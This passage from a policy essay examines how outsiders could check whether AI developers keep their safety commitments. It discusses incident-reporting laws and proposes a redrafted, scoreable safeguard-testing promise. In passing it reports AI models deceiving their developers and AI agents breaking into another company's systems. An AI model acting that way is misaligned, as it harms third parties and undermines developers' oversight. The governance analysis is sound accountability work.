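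Researchers will see few of these reports, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law and its protections don't cover reports to journalists, watchdogs or outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If staff become afraid to talk, watchdogs and embedded evaluators will tend to miss the same breaches, and an estimate based on their two lists will be too low.

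Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, but the reports cover events rather than broken promises. The definition of an incident is also narrow. For instance, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also qualify. Individual reports are exempt from the public records law, and the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information from 2029.

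California requires incident reports, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the break-in didn't trigger any of the state's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

A researcher could use incident reports to find out which promises had come into force, such as a promise to investigate any incident within a week. But a developer can skip a safety review without causing an incident, so the researcher could not count breaches by counting incidents.

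### When full access gives no verdict

None of these sources settles what a vague provision requires. One such provision is the promise, adapted earlier from Anthropic's framework of May 2025, to review how safeguards perform "on a reasonable cadence". If an auditor found signed records of reviews in January and October, the auditor would know the exact dates, which outsiders did not know before the audit, but would still have to decide whether nine months is a reasonable interval.

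The developer may explain that the safeguards had hardly changed in that time. A critic may reply that new ways to defeat them appear every month. Both can be true, and the auditor can't learn from more documents which one should decide what counts as "reasonable". The auditor might accept the developer's reading, call the gap a deviation, or leave the provision unscored.

To get a verdict, the parties have to settle the standard before anyone applies it. A provision that outsiders can score needs to specify what evidence counts, who judges it, when that person records the judgement, and what follows if the record is missing. The promise about safeguards could become:

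> We will test the safeguards of every released model against the attacks in Annex A at least once every 90 days. The independent assessor named in Annex B will decide from the test logs whether each test covered the whole list, and will sign and date the decision within 14 days of the test. We will publish the decision and its date, without technical details, within a further 7 days. If no new decision is on our website 111 days after the previous test, we have missed the review.

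The logs are the evidence, so a blog post about the company's commitment to safety would not count. The assessor judges coverage, which prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that a partial test was enough. The 14-day limit puts the judgement on record before a later incident can influence it. Anyone can then check the date online, so a missed review can be recorded as a breach without a leak or an audit.

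The last sentence counts silence as failure, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. But here the developer has agreed to the rule in advance and has to publish only a date and a decision, which should help attackers very little. Silence is therefore much better evidence of a breach, and the false alarm rate should be low.

The new wording also has drawbacks. Testing every ninety days may be too frequent for a model that few people use and far too infrequent in the week after someone publishes a new attack. Annex A will go out of date, and staff may spend their time on the listed attacks when an unlisted one is more dangerous. The provision also sets no standard for how well the safeguards must perform, so a developer could run every test on time, fail them all and still comply. The original promise had the same gap, and a pass mark would be hard to set for models that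 don't yet exist.

An exception could restore some flexibility by letting the developer postpone a test if it published the reason and a new date before the deadline passed. Coders could record postponements separately, so that readers could see if a developer postponed every test. But without a limit on postponements, the provision would become discretionary again.

Alternatively, the framework could keep the vague word and appoint someone other than the developer to apply it. It could promise reviews "at intervals that the assessor considers reasonable" and require the assessor to publish each interval, with reasons, before it begins. The assessor could shorten the interval when a new attack appears, much as Lanius would leave hard cases to a judge. The score would then depend on how strict the assessor was, and a developer that could choose its own assessor might look for a lenient one.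 To measure how much the choice of assessor mattered, a second assessor could set intervals for a random sample of models without seeing the first's decisions.
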